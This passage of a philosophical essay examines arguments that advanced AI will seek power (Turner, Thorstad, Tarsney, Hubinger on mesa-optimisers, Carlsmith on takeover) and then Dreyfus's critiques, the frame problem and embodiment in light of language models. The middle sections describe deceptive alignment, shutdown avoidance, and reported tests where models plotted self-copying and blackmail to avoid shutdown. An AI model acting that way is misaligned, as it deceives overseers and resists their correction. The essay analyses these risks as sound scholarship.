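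For trained systems, the training process is retargetable if changing the reward function changes what the agent learns to do. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game about exploring a temple full of traps. DQN, an early deep-learning method, never learned to leave the first room, so no change in the rewards for items could send it elsewhere. Go-Explore, a method that explores far better, should be much easier to redirect. They speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so will more often produce agents that seek power. On this view, the agents of 2022 were harmless because they couldn't learn long enough sequences of actions.

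The step from reward functions to what a network has learned remains the weak point. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reviews a 2023 attempt to close this gap, in which Krakovna and Kramar argued that an agent that has learned some goal compatible with its training will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. The review leaves open whether the most advanced trained systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable. It also cites Turner's own caution that trained policies do not optimise reward, so results about optimal policies may not transfer to them.

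### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad's main objection is that even Goal Pursuit isn't enough to support an argument for catastrophe. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe needs what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that agents would probably seek so much power that getting it would permanently disempower humanity.

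Thorstad (2024) rightly argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the theorems prove much less than this. They concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents would also gather resources at others' expense. Thorstad cites work by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who found that very few values converge if one assumes little about an AI's designers: preserving options, preserving current aims and leaving less to chance. Disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer others to interact with.

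His 2026 paper adds a puzzle called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the system can move around in but never leave. In the four-state example, A might become 97 states in which the system counts different numbers of sheep. The best of the 100 end states is then in Dreamland 97 times in 100. Either most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case the danger has an easy fix, or they would see that its states are all much the same, in which case counting states gives little evidence about shutdown. This is a good objection to the counting, because the count depends on how someone divides the world into states. It is a much weaker objection to Bostrom's older argument. A system whose goal concerns the number of paperclips in the world would rank all 97 kinds of sheep-counting about equally, and would have the same reason to avoid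 them as to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn anything about real agents from the shuffles. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If those two values were swapped, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Likewise, developers don't pick an AI's goals by shuffling. If training makes shutdown the top-ranked outcome nine times in ten, the system in the example turns right one time in ten, whether that leads to three states or three million. Turner and colleagues had already conceded part of this when they noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They still argue that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage the wrong kind of power-seeking, but we can't work out how hard from the theorems.

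Another objection, from the 2024 paper, is more directly about representation. Thorstad thinks the theorists imagine an agent wise enough to defeat humanity but model it with simple reinforcement learning, which most researchers consider inadequate even for human thought. Human cognition, he says, involves "sophisticated symbolic representations" and reasoning with them. This is nearly the reverse of Dreyfus's complaint about symbolic AI. Thorstad's objection has limited force against the theorems, because their reward functions describe which outcomes an agent's choices favour, not how the agent thinks. But he is right that an agent able to understand reasons against seizing power might act on them.

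To show that language models understand such reasons, he asked GPT-4o, by then far from the best model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral grounds. But a model's answer about a hypothetical case is weak evidence of what it will do during a task. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, answering a similar objection from Rory Svarc, point to tests in which one model plotted to overwrite a competitor with a copy of itself and another attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown. These tests show that a model's grasp of morality doesn't guarantee that it will act morally, but they don't show how often models would do such things in ordinary use, because researchers set up the scenarios.

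Cappelen and colleagues concede that an AI might want some power without wanting enough to destroy anyone, but they reply that deterrence keeps the peace between states only when the states are roughly comparable in strength. They also suggest assuming more about an AI's surroundings. If people constantly replace AI systems, take what they produce and frustrate their goals, a desire for self-preservation becomes more dangerous. Their argument works even if instrumental convergence lowers the chance of successful alignment by only a few percentage points, so it relies on a much weaker claim than the one Thorstad attacks.

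Tarsney gives the most careful reply. He drops rewards and Markov decision processes and considers an agent that maximises expected utility, with a utility function drawn at random. One position gives the agent more power than another if the agent can bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that it could from the other position, plus some that it couldn't. He proves that such an agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. Staying alive usually gives an agent more power than dying, since a living agent could get roughly the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

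Often, though, neither position includes the other. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving equal chances of the other three. The other lets it give any single outcome a 1/2 chance, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that assigns utility 0 to one outcome and 1 to the others expects 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that assigns 1 to one outcome and 0 to the others expects 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. We can't predict which position an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals.

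Tarsney thinks the problem largely disappears when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Every expected-utility maximiser likes absolute power at least as much as any other position, and most would give up a lot for it unless their prospects were already very good. This gives the agent some of the strong motive that Thorstad found missing. But the argument applies to an agent far stronger than everyone else. In a world of many rivals of similar strength, Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict relatively little.

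His proofs also assume that agents maximise expected utility, which he calls "undeniably a substantive assumption". He is sceptical of the argument that sufficiently optimised agents must do so. An agent can maximise expected utility without storing a utility function, but all its choices must fit one. Thorstad mentions this assumption too but sets it aside, so almost the whole exchange is about which goals an AI would have and how far it would go to achieve them. The anti-representationalists raise the prior question of whether the system has anything that works like a goal. They could be wrong about that even if Thorstad is right about everything else.

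### Learned optimisers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues make the strongest assumptions about inner structure in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". This definition depends on the system's structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

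Training is a search through possible settings of a network's weights. Hubinger and colleagues worry that it might produce a network that also searches. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser, and worry that its objective might differ from the one used in training. In their example, an agent learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might head skilfully for the red objects.

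They offer a toy model of when training would produce such a network. Suppose training has a total budget $P$ of optimisation and must cover $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. The network does an amount $x$ of searching for itself in each situation, and training has to spend $f(x)$ to produce a network capable of that. The best division of labour is the $x$ that maximises

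$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

If, for example, $f(x) = x^2$, the best amount of internal search is $x = N/2$, where $N$ is the number of kinds of situation, so doubling $N$ doubles the best amount of search as long as the budget allows it. Simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses, but a network might have to learn something like a search through moves to play chess well. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that their model relies on questionable simplifications.

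If trained networks turned out to contain no search and no explicit objective, this argument would not apply to them, but some of the danger would remain. The agent that heads for red objects, for example, could in principle do so through learned maze-running habits, without any search. Deceptive alignment, the most worrying case in the paper, depends more on inner structure. In that case, the network understands the training objective and scores well on it only as a means to a different objective of its own. This seems to require a model of the training process, a way of predicting the results of good behaviour, and an objective that lasts beyond the present task.

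In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say that they ultimately worry about optimisation towards a "coherent but unsafe objective", and that it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for this. So they treat internal search as a reason to expect a certain kind of behaviour, and the harm would come from that behaviour.

### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) lists its premises, which makes the argument's requirements easier to check. Each premise assumes the ones before it, and all concern the period up to 2070.

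1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, make plans in pursuit of objectives using models of the world, and model fairly accurately what gaining power over people would achieve. *This needs a world model, a planner and objectives.*
2. There are strong incentives to build and use such systems. *This is a claim about developers, but it assumes that the parts in premise 1 are worth having.*
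3. Systems of this kind that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use. *This needs objectives that can go wrong.*
4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage. *This concerns behaviour, though the cause has to be a problem with their objectives.*
5. The problem grows until humanity as a whole has permanently lost power. *This needs only behaviour, and enough capability to succeed.*
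6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. *This is a judgement about value and needs nothing from the system.*

A language model that writes out a plan and then follows it could qualify. The system doesn't need a utility function, and the plan doesn't have to be inside a neural network. Carlsmith says that being unclear about abstractions like "planning" is one of the most likely ways for an argument like his to mislead.

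Carlsmith's premise 1 says only that people will be able to build systems with a world model and a planner, not that intelligence requires them. It could still be true even if Brooks is right that a robot can manage without either. Chapman's doubts about plans are a bigger problem for premise 2, because developers would have less commercial reason to build planners if machines could do nearly all valuable work without planning.

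Carlsmith's later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, describes what would make attempting a takeover rational for an AI. The AI would need a certain capacity to plan in pursuit of goals, goals of a certain kind, and circumstances in which takeover looks better than the alternatives. Thorstad mostly disputes the assumptions about goals and circumstances, while the anti-representationalists dispute the one about planning.

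### Systems that only steer outcomes

One can argue that an AI is dangerous without mentioning its inner parts. In a 2023 report on scheming, Carlsmith assumed only that people will predict certain advanced AIs well by treating them as if they pursued goals. This resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system counts as an agent if treating it this way reliably predicts what it does.

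In this version of the argument, goal-directed behaviour is enough to make a system dangerous. Attempts to stop or correct the system are one more change in circumstances, so it will tend to produce its outcome despite them. If the outcome is harmful and the system is capable enough, people lose control of it.

The weak step is the assumption that a system that compensates for some disturbances will also work around human interference. The governor copes with a changing load but not with an engineer who disconnects the linkage. A chess program finds a way round almost anything its opponent does on the board but does nothing to stop someone from unplugging it. We have to test a given system to find out whether it works around people too. If a planner's world model includes its own off-switch, though, we have a reason to expect it to resist being switched off even before we test it. An argument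 from behaviour alone applies to far more systems but gives much less warning about untested situations.

The table sets out what each argument requires of the system itself.

| Argument | World model | Planner | Utility function or stored goal | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro: basic drives | Yes, including a model of itself | Yes, at least for changes to itself | Goals from the start; a utility function develops later | Seeks goals and improves itself |
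| Bostrom: power is useful for most goals | No | No | No | None in particular |
| Bostrom: agents will pursue power | Not for habits learned in training; probably for new strategies | Same as for the world model | Not necessarily a separate item | Takes steps that serve its goal |
| Turner and colleagues: optimal policies | No | No | No; the reward function can be outside the system | Optimal for its reward function |
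| Turner and Tadepalli: retargetable training | No | No | No | Changes with the reward function used in training |
| Tarsney: random utility functions | Not as a part, but choices must fit the true probabilities | No | Not stored, but choices must fit a utility function | Maximises expected utility |
| Hubinger and colleagues: learned optimisers | Yes, if it scores options by their results | Internal search, usually over plans | Yes, an explicit objective | Scores well in training and may diverge later |
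| Carlsmith: power-seeking | Yes, including the effects of gaining power | Yes | Objectives, but no utility function | Seeks power in unintended ways |
| Steering outcomes | No | No | No | Keeps reaching an outcome despite interference |

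## Rules, relevance and common sense

Dreyfus's claim that nobody can write down everyday understanding as facts and rules has been tested for longer than any of the critics' other claims. Programmers tried for about thirty years, and a few kept going much longer. Most ran into some version of the frame problem, which is how a system can work out which of the things it knows are relevant now, and which stay true when something changes.

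### Painting, moving and making tea

The frame problem began as a technical nuisance that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, while working out how to express actions in formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. Suppose a program paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The program can deduce that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, because the rules don't include the fact that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged.

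A programmer can add that statement, but most actions don't change most properties, so a program with $M$ actions and $N$ properties needs almost $M \times N$ such statements. For 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000 statements.

The obvious remedy is to assume, as Shakey's planner did, that nothing changes except what the rules specify. Building this assumption into formal logic was much harder. In classical logic, a new fact can never cancel an earlier conclusion, but the conclusion that the object kept its color has to be withdrawn if we learn that someone moved it into a pot of paint. Logicians eventually found several adequate solutions, and few of them now regard the technical problem as serious.

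Philosophers took over the name for a wider problem. When a robot that stores its knowledge as sentences takes a teacup out of a cupboard, it has to update the location of the cup and of any spoon in it, but not the temperature of the room. A robot that knows as much as a person can't recheck everything each time it moves, so it should consider only what is relevant. But relevance depends on the job. A robot making tea needs to consider that it can now fill the cup, while one cleaning the cupboard needs to consider the patch of shelf where the cup stood.

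In *Frame Problem*, Lormand (1998) considers the philosophers' objections only superficially related to the original problem. Either way, the logicians' success with painting and moving does not show how the robot should choose which facts to think about.

### The jockey's quarrel

Dreyfus (1965) raised the wider problem before the narrow one had a name. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, he imagined a program that bets on horses. He allowed that it might do better than an average tipster if it knew each horse's age, jockey and past results. But a horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner, and now and then such a fact decides the race. A program that checks every such fact will never finish, and one that leaves some kinds out will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Dreyfus thought that people avoid this dilemma because such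 possibilities stay on the fringes of their consciousness, where they are available without being checked one by one.

In the 1970s Minsky proposed that programs could limit what they consider by using frames, which are stored descriptions of typical situations, such as a child's birthday party. As Dreyfus and Dreyfus explain, the top level of a frame holds what is always true of the situation. Below it are slots filled with default values, which the program replaces when it learns the details. A program using the party frame would assume there were a cake and presents, and would ignore the carpet.

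Suppose a child at the party starts choking on a grape. The program has to switch to a frame for medical emergencies, so it has to recognise that the choking sound matters and the other noises don't. If another frame specifies which noises matter, the program needs a way to select that frame too. Dreyfus called this "a regress of frames for recognizing relevant frames for recognizing relevant facts".

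A programmer can stop the regress by deciding that certain features always call up certain frames, which works as long as the programmer has foreseen everything that could matter. The argument therefore shows that a machine built from written descriptions must at some point pick out what is relevant without consulting another description, but it doesn't prove that a machine can't find what is relevant.

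The philosopher Jerry Fodor reached a similar impasse, although unlike Dreyfus he believed that thinking is computation over sentence-like inner representations. He held that anything a person knows could turn out to be relevant to anything else, and he saw this as a fundamental barrier to explaining in computational terms how people form beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that fast lookup doesn't solve this problem. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but someone first has to realise that those are the things to search for.

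### Predictions, small worlds and a very large database

The symbolic researchers had expected quick progress. In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs. In 1965 he predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. By 1967 no computer had become chess champion or proved an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. AI systems have since proved important theorems, but they are trained networks, not programs of the kind Simon was writing. Dreyfus was right to doubt Simon's schedule, and largely right that programs of that kind would not achieve what Simon predicted.

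Around 1970, researchers at MIT worked on "micro-worlds", artificial situations with so few features that a programmer could list everything that might matter. The best known was the setting for SHRDLU, a program by Terry Winograd that obeyed English commands about a simulated collection of blocks. The researchers planned to make such worlds more realistic and gradually join them together. Dreyfus and Dreyfus objected that everyday life doesn't divide up like this. Activities such as business and the theatre make sense only against a background of concerns that people already share, so nobody can create that background by joining small worlds together. The follow-up projects failed, and Winograd lost faith in the approach and began teaching Heidegger to computer science students.

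Expert systems, which had considerable commercial success in the 1980s, were deliberately narrow. Their builders interviewed specialists and wrote down the specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections, and its recommendations compared well with those of specialists. But McCarthy pointed out in 1984 that for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die first, and MYCIN had no rule about keeping the patient alive during treatment.

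Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to supply the common sense that expert systems lacked. Over about four decades, he and his staff entered tens of millions of statements, largely by hand, far more than the few million facts that Minsky had thought would be enough. Lenat had planned for Cyc to learn the rest of common sense by reading, but it never did, though it found some commercial uses. Its builders also had to divide the statements into "microtheories", each with its own assumptions, so the program needed to work out which microtheories applied to a question, which is the kind of choice Dreyfus's regress is about. It is hard to think of a fairer trial, and Cyc's failure strongly supports Dreyfus's claim about facts and rules, although it doesn't prove that the task is impossible.

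### The chess game Dreyfus lost

Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", which was roughly true at the time. A program by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. People often say Dreyfus claimed that a computer would never play good chess, and they usually have the 1965 sentence in mind. But he granted that a machine could in principle calculate a finite game like chess to the end, so his objection to chess programs was only practical.

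A couple of years later, the MIT mathematician Seymour Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt, and the program beat him easily. When a newsletter printed the game next to his sentence, Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact, not made a prediction.

Dreyfus was right about the sentence, but the rest of his report was less cautious. He classed chess among the activities in which significant progress would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". To play well, he argued, a program has to know when a piece is in danger, which depends on much of the rest of the position, including whether other pieces are in danger. A program whose definition of danger ignores this will play crudely, while one whose definition takes everything into account will go round in a circle and be unable to play at all. Dreyfus admitted that he didn't know how complete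 the definition had to be for good play. Digital computers later played superhuman chess without getting stuck in this circle, and some later programs play very well without even searching ahead. Dreyfus had not said that this could never happen, but his reasons for pessimism about chess were bad.

Papert (1968) replied to the whole report in a long and often insulting memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He answered the horse-racing example by saying that people overlook jockeys' quarrels too. He argued that Dreyfus was faulting machines for lacking an infallibility that no human has, and called this the "superhuman human fallacy". This answers the example as Dreyfus stated it, but not the regress. People make mistakes about relevance, but they usually notice a choking child, and their fallibility doesn't explain how.

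Papert did better against another of Dreyfus's circles. Dreyfus had argued that the meaning of each word in a text depends on the context, while the context depends on the words, so that a computer would have to settle every word before it could settle any. Papert offered a pair of equations:

$$x + y = 101, \qquad x - y = 99.$$

Neither equation determines $x$ or $y$ on its own, but together they give $x = 100$ and $y = 1$, which shows that things that depend on each other can be worked out at the same time.

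Two more of Papert's points look even better today. He complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the tiny machines of the 1950s and never asked what one with a million times the capacity could do. He also described a program that recognises building blocks and is made up of low-level machine instructions, none of which refers to edges or cubes. Someone watching the machine sort blocks might never be able to state its criterion for a cube, even though it follows strict rules throughout.

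But Papert was wrong about where success would come from. He thought intelligence would come from a great deal of knowledge and well-defined operations on that knowledge, which is close to the idea behind Cyc. He dismissed as romantics the people who expected it to emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines, but today's language models started as networks with random weights.

### Relevance without written rules

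Language models find what is relevant in a text mainly through a mechanism called attention. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query of token $i$ with the key of each token $j$ it can draw on, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}.$$

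Here $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large when the query and the key match well, and $d$ is the length of the lists. The network adds up the values in proportion to these weights, so token $i$ receives information mostly from the tokens that match it best. Many layers repeat this process, each working on the results of the one before. Training shapes the queries and keys.

Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, discuss a pair of sentences that shows why this helps: "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her." SYSTRAN, a translation program based on written rules, works one sentence at a time, so it might well choose the bird, giving "Il a vu son canard". A language model that has read both sentences can take the football into account when it translates "duck". If the scaled matches with "football", "saw" and "He" at this point are 2, 1 and 0, and the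 other words are ignored, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so "football" has the most influence.

Nobody wrote a rule that footballs are relevant to the meaning of "duck". The regress doesn't start, because the network doesn't have to choose which words to examine before it examines them. A text of 1,000 tokens has at most a million pairs, and modern hardware can compare them quickly. What the network has learned is in its weights, which act on the text directly, without a further description of when to use them.

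This supports Dreyfus on method, because machines began to cope with open-ended situations after researchers stopped trying to write everyday knowledge down. But he was wrong about what digital computers could do. In his 1965 report he quoted a suggestion by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that translation and pattern recognition might need a computer whose individual components "do not carry out simple, easily described functions". Dreyfus agreed and concluded that such a machine could not be digital. Trained networks fit Shannon's description well, yet they run on digital chips.

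Even if rules about ducks and footballs can't capture what people understand, a machine that follows only rules of arithmetic can still learn to respond much as people do. The mistake was to treat these two issues as one. Papert's block-sorting program already illustrated the difference. Language models also undermine Fodor's reason for pessimism, since they are computers and a detail anywhere in a long text can change their answer. They can't refute his theory itself, because it is about human minds.

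### Easy questions that models get wrong

*Watson & Holmes* (2026) describes the standard tests of common sense in language models, most of which are multiple-choice. CommonsenseQA has about 12,000 questions on everyday knowledge, WinoGrande has 44,000 sentences in which the model must work out which noun a pronoun refers to, and PIQA has 21,000 questions about practical actions and the properties of objects. Models do very well on these tests, so researchers now look for questions that are easy for people and hard for models.

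*BrainBench* (2026) has 100 such questions in 20 categories. In March 2026 it reported results for eight models, each of which answered every question ten times. The Claude models got 74 to 80 per cent right, the GPT-5.4 models 70 to 74 per cent and the much older GPT-4o models about 40 per cent. In the hardest categories, which involve an unstated physical constraint or the wrong vantage point, the average over all the models was only 40 per cent. That average includes the older models, so the newer ones probably did somewhat better. The questions target known weaknesses, so the scores don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. Developers have also released stronger models since.

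*ProRAC* (2025) tested how language models reason about actions and found that their errors matched three old problems of symbolic AI. The models lost track of what an action leaves unchanged, which is the original frame problem. They also missed indirect effects, such as a spoon moving with the cup it is in, and overlooked conditions that an action requires. The models included DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, both well behind the current best, but the result shows that giving up formal logic didn't remove these difficulties.

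*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) contains the closest thing to a test of the jockey's quarrel. It includes 500 questions about everyday choices in which the prompt states the fact that should decide the matter, but something else in the prompt suggests a different answer. Such a question might come from someone whose phone is broken and who asks how to let a friend know they will be late. Friends and delays suggest a phone call, but the broken phone rules that out. A question counted as a failure if any of the models tested got it wrong. There were 211 failures, or 42.2 per cent, but an individual model may have failed far less often. Failures were more common among questions about means of communication (6 of 20) than among those in which the misleading cue was a label attached to something (8 of 66).

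Dreyfus's betting program either had too many possible facts to consider or had no access to the one that mattered. These models have the deciding fact but sometimes give it too little weight. This is also a failure of relevance, but it is much more like a human error, and better training could plausibly reduce it.

### Was the problem solved or avoided?

One can argue that training solved the frame problem. A language model responds sensibly, and in reasonable time, to an enormous range of situations that no programmer listed in advance. It makes mistakes, but if those showed that it hadn't solved the problem, people's mistakes would show that they hadn't either. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), though critical of deep learning, grants that current networks appear to have solved the mechanical problem Dreyfus identified.

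On the other reading, the builders avoided the frame problem because people had already solved it for them. Someone who writes about a horse race mentions the jockey's quarrel if it mattered and leaves out what the jockey had for breakfast. A network trained on billions of such texts picks up the results of these choices about what is relevant. Even a test of the frame problem can do some of this selecting for the model. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) restates the problem as a prompt in ordinary language, and whoever writes a prompt has to decide which facts to mention.

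A puzzle of Fodor's supports this second reading. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching on the fridge then turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon, so the assumption that actions leave most things unchanged holds only for a sensible choice of properties. Language models get a sensible choice from human vocabulary, which has words for cups and colours but, outside philosophy, no word for fridgeons.

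Dreyfus charged that Brooks and Agre avoided the problem of relevance by deciding in advance what could matter to their systems. This charge doesn't fit language models, whose developers made no such decision. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) offers an updated version, that models remain limited to the data they were trained on, and calls it the "prediction frame problem". This is partly right, since a model's weights normally stay the same while people use it. But models can use a new word defined in a prompt, and an agent working on a large program has to find the few files that matter among thousands that nobody has sorted for it.

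It also seems unfair to disqualify a machine for learning from people what matters. Children learn much of it that way, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus themselves described everyday coping as part of our socialisation. It is therefore closer to the truth to say that language models have imperfectly solved the problem of picking out what is relevant than that they have avoided it. They don't answer the older philosophical question of how a set of stored sentences could capture relevance, because they don't work from stored sentences.

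Several of Dreyfus's successors want more from machines than good performance. *The Metaphysics We Train* argues that networks calculate relevance without caring about anything, and *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) attributes models' false statements to their lack of an existential grounding in a world. In *What Can Computers Do Now?*, Schuering and Schmid say that Dreyfus has not been fully disproved, partly because machines predict what they should do without knowing what they are doing. Papert had warned against replacing the question of whether a machine can do a job with the question of whether its inner experience would resemble ours, and some of these objections do that.

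But Dreyfus also had a reason to expect a difference in performance. According to Physics World's *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together*, he thought a Heideggerian account of the mind would show why the frame problem doesn't occur, rather than solve it. People are already involved in a situation in which some things matter to them, and he believed this involvement depends on having a human body and human needs.

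## Bodies, needs and seeing the same similarities

Dreyfus's main argument that human-like intelligence needs a human-like body is about learning from examples. He and his brother Stuart aimed it at neural networks, which they took more seriously than symbolic programs because a network could acquire some everyday understanding without anyone having to write it down. They worried that a network might learn from our examples without learning what we meant by them.

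### What counts as the same type

A network is useful only if it generalises, which means responding to a new case as it learned to respond to examples of the same type. In 1988 Dreyfus and Dreyfus asked what makes a new case one of the same type. Suppose a trainer shows a network pictures of mugs, and it later accepts a flowerpot as a mug. The trainer will call this a mistake, but one could equally say that the network had learned a different category, perhaps "round containers", to which the flowerpot belongs. The brothers compared this with intelligence tests that ask how a sequence continues. Every sequence can continue in more than one way, and the question works only because most people agree on which continuation is simple and reasonable.

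A little counting shows how serious the problem is. Take 1,000 objects and count any set of them as a category, however odd. There are $2^{1000}$ categories. If the trainer says of ten objects whether they belong, $2^{990}$ categories still fit the answers. Now pick any of the other 990 objects. The share of the remaining categories that include it is

$$\frac{2^{989}}{2^{990}} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

A learner that gives every category equal weight therefore cannot tell whether the new object belongs. It must favour some categories over others to generalise at all, and they must be roughly the ones people favour if it is to generalise as people do.

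Engineers can build in a preference by designing a network that can find only certain categories. Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought this was fine for toy problems. But they argued that in real situations the right way to generalise depends on the context, and such a network would have only the intelligence its designer had built in for one context.

Dreyfus (2002), in *Intelligence without representation* (which shares its title with Brooks's paper), explains why people generalise alike. Our brains have a common architecture, so some features of perception are in place before we learn anything. Our bodies also give us similar experiences in a similar order. Things within reach get our attention early and often, and the ways we can grasp them become similarities that we all notice. Finally, we each come to treat situations as alike when the same response to them works out well, and we find similar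 things satisfying.

A network without a body has no up or down, no front or back, no easiest direction to move in and no feelings about success or failure. Dreyfus said the odds were "overwhelming" that such a network would not see the similarities we see, tell the relevant from the irrelevant as we do, or notice what is obvious to us, so it would look "hopelessly stupid" to us.

Dreyfus had put the point even more strongly in 1996, when he wrote in *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment* that networks "will not be able to acquire our skills" until somebody puts them into robots with bodies structured like ours. One of his examples is a chair, which invites us to sit because we get tired, our knees bend the right way, and we grew up among people who sit on chairs. It wouldn't invite a flamingo to sit, or someone in traditional Japan.

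The 1988 version was more cautious. The brothers wrote that "perhaps" a network would have to share the brain's size, architecture and initial connections. They thought it would need a human-like body and human-like needs only if it learned from its own experience, not if a trainer chose the associations it learned. The later essays dropped this exemption, but the 1996 essay made one for chess. Dreyfus thought a being without a body could master chess by playing on an imagined board, because it could learn to distinguish the patterns just by playing.

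### Networks that never had a body

Language models fit Dreyfus's description of an alien network almost perfectly. They start from random weights, have no posture and don't get tired. Yet they do well on tests of common sense and on long programming tasks. If you give a model three examples and ask for more of the same kind, it usually gives you the kind you had in mind, even though the examples also fit countless other kinds. The version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2022 worked with text alone, so images aren't essential either. The 1996 prediction was wrong about a wide range of human skills, and the odds Dreyfus gave in 2002 were badly off.

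Someone could defend him by saying he meant practical coping, such as using doors and hammers, and not answering questions about them. That defence covers part of what he said, but he also predicted that a bodiless network would be unable to tell what is relevant or notice what is obvious, and models do both tolerably well. He also applied his account of skill to chess masters as well as tennis players, so he didn't confine it to physical activity.

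The more cautious argument of 1988 is harder to refute. In its first stage of training, a language model doesn't learn from its own experiences. The text supplies every correct answer, so one could say that the model has a trainer who specifies the associations. But nobody wrote the text to teach the model particular categories. The brothers contrasted a learner in the world with a pupil whose teacher has a definition in mind, and a language model doesn't fit either description.

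### Similarities in the written record

Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, use Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to identify what Dreyfus overlooked. Deep Blue stored 700,000 games by grandmasters, though people usually credit its victory to brute calculation. When a position had come up in one of those games, the program checked which moves had followed, how often players had chosen them, how highly those players were ranked and how the games had ended. It gave a bonus to moves that did well by these measures, and sometimes played such a move without calculating ahead.

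Dreyfus had considered chess programs that try every possible line of play, programs that use a mathematical shortcut and programs that use experts' rules of thumb. He argued that the rules of thumb would never be good enough, because experts can't put what they know into rules. Martin and Williams don't dispute this, but they argue that Deep Blue didn't need such rules because it used records of experts' games, which they call the "sedimented by-product" of intelligent behaviour. They describe these records as a kind of early language model, with chess notation as its language.

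Martin and Williams don't discuss bodies, but their point easily extends to them. People write about sitting down on, getting up from and falling off chairs, stools and low walls, so these words appear in similar sentences. A network that has to predict the next word will do better if it processes them in similar ways. It can therefore learn, without a body, a similarity that exists because human beings have knees and get tired.

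Text supplies rough substitutes for two of the three things that Dreyfus thought our bodies provide. People often write about what they handle, want and fear, so the frequency of topics in text partly follows the frequency of experiences in human life. A network in training succeeds when it gives a high probability to the word a person wrote, so human satisfactions help determine which answers count as right. Text offers no substitute for the third, brain architecture, and the design behind language models is unlikely to have human categories built in, because it also works for images and sound. But sharing a brain's architecture may matter less to a learner that gets far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

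With this repair, the argument requires somebody to have a body, but not necessarily the learner. That is a plausible account of where a language model gets its common sense, but it no longer shows that machines without bodies are limited, at least in areas where people have written a lot.

Some of Dreyfus's successors accept the first half of this and resist the second. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* grants that models exploit "the sediment of human worldhood encoded in language", but calls the result "flat", because words in the model relate only to other words. In its main example, a user asks how Galileo's lessons influenced Aristotle, and the model explains at length, although Aristotle died almost 1,900 years before Galileo was born. The paper concedes that the newest models are less likely to make this mistake, but attributes the improvement to later training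 and look-up tools, which it says hide the flatness without removing it. This makes the claim hard to test, because failures count as evidence of flatness but no amount of success could count against it.

The repaired argument is easier to test, because it implies that models without bodies should do worst on things people know through their bodies and rarely write down. Low scores on *BrainBench* questions about unstated physical constraints fit this, although those questions target known weaknesses.

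### Right answers from a different category

The starting point of the brothers' argument has held up best. A network that gives the expected answers may have learned a different category from ours, and we can find out only from a case that belongs to one category but not the other.

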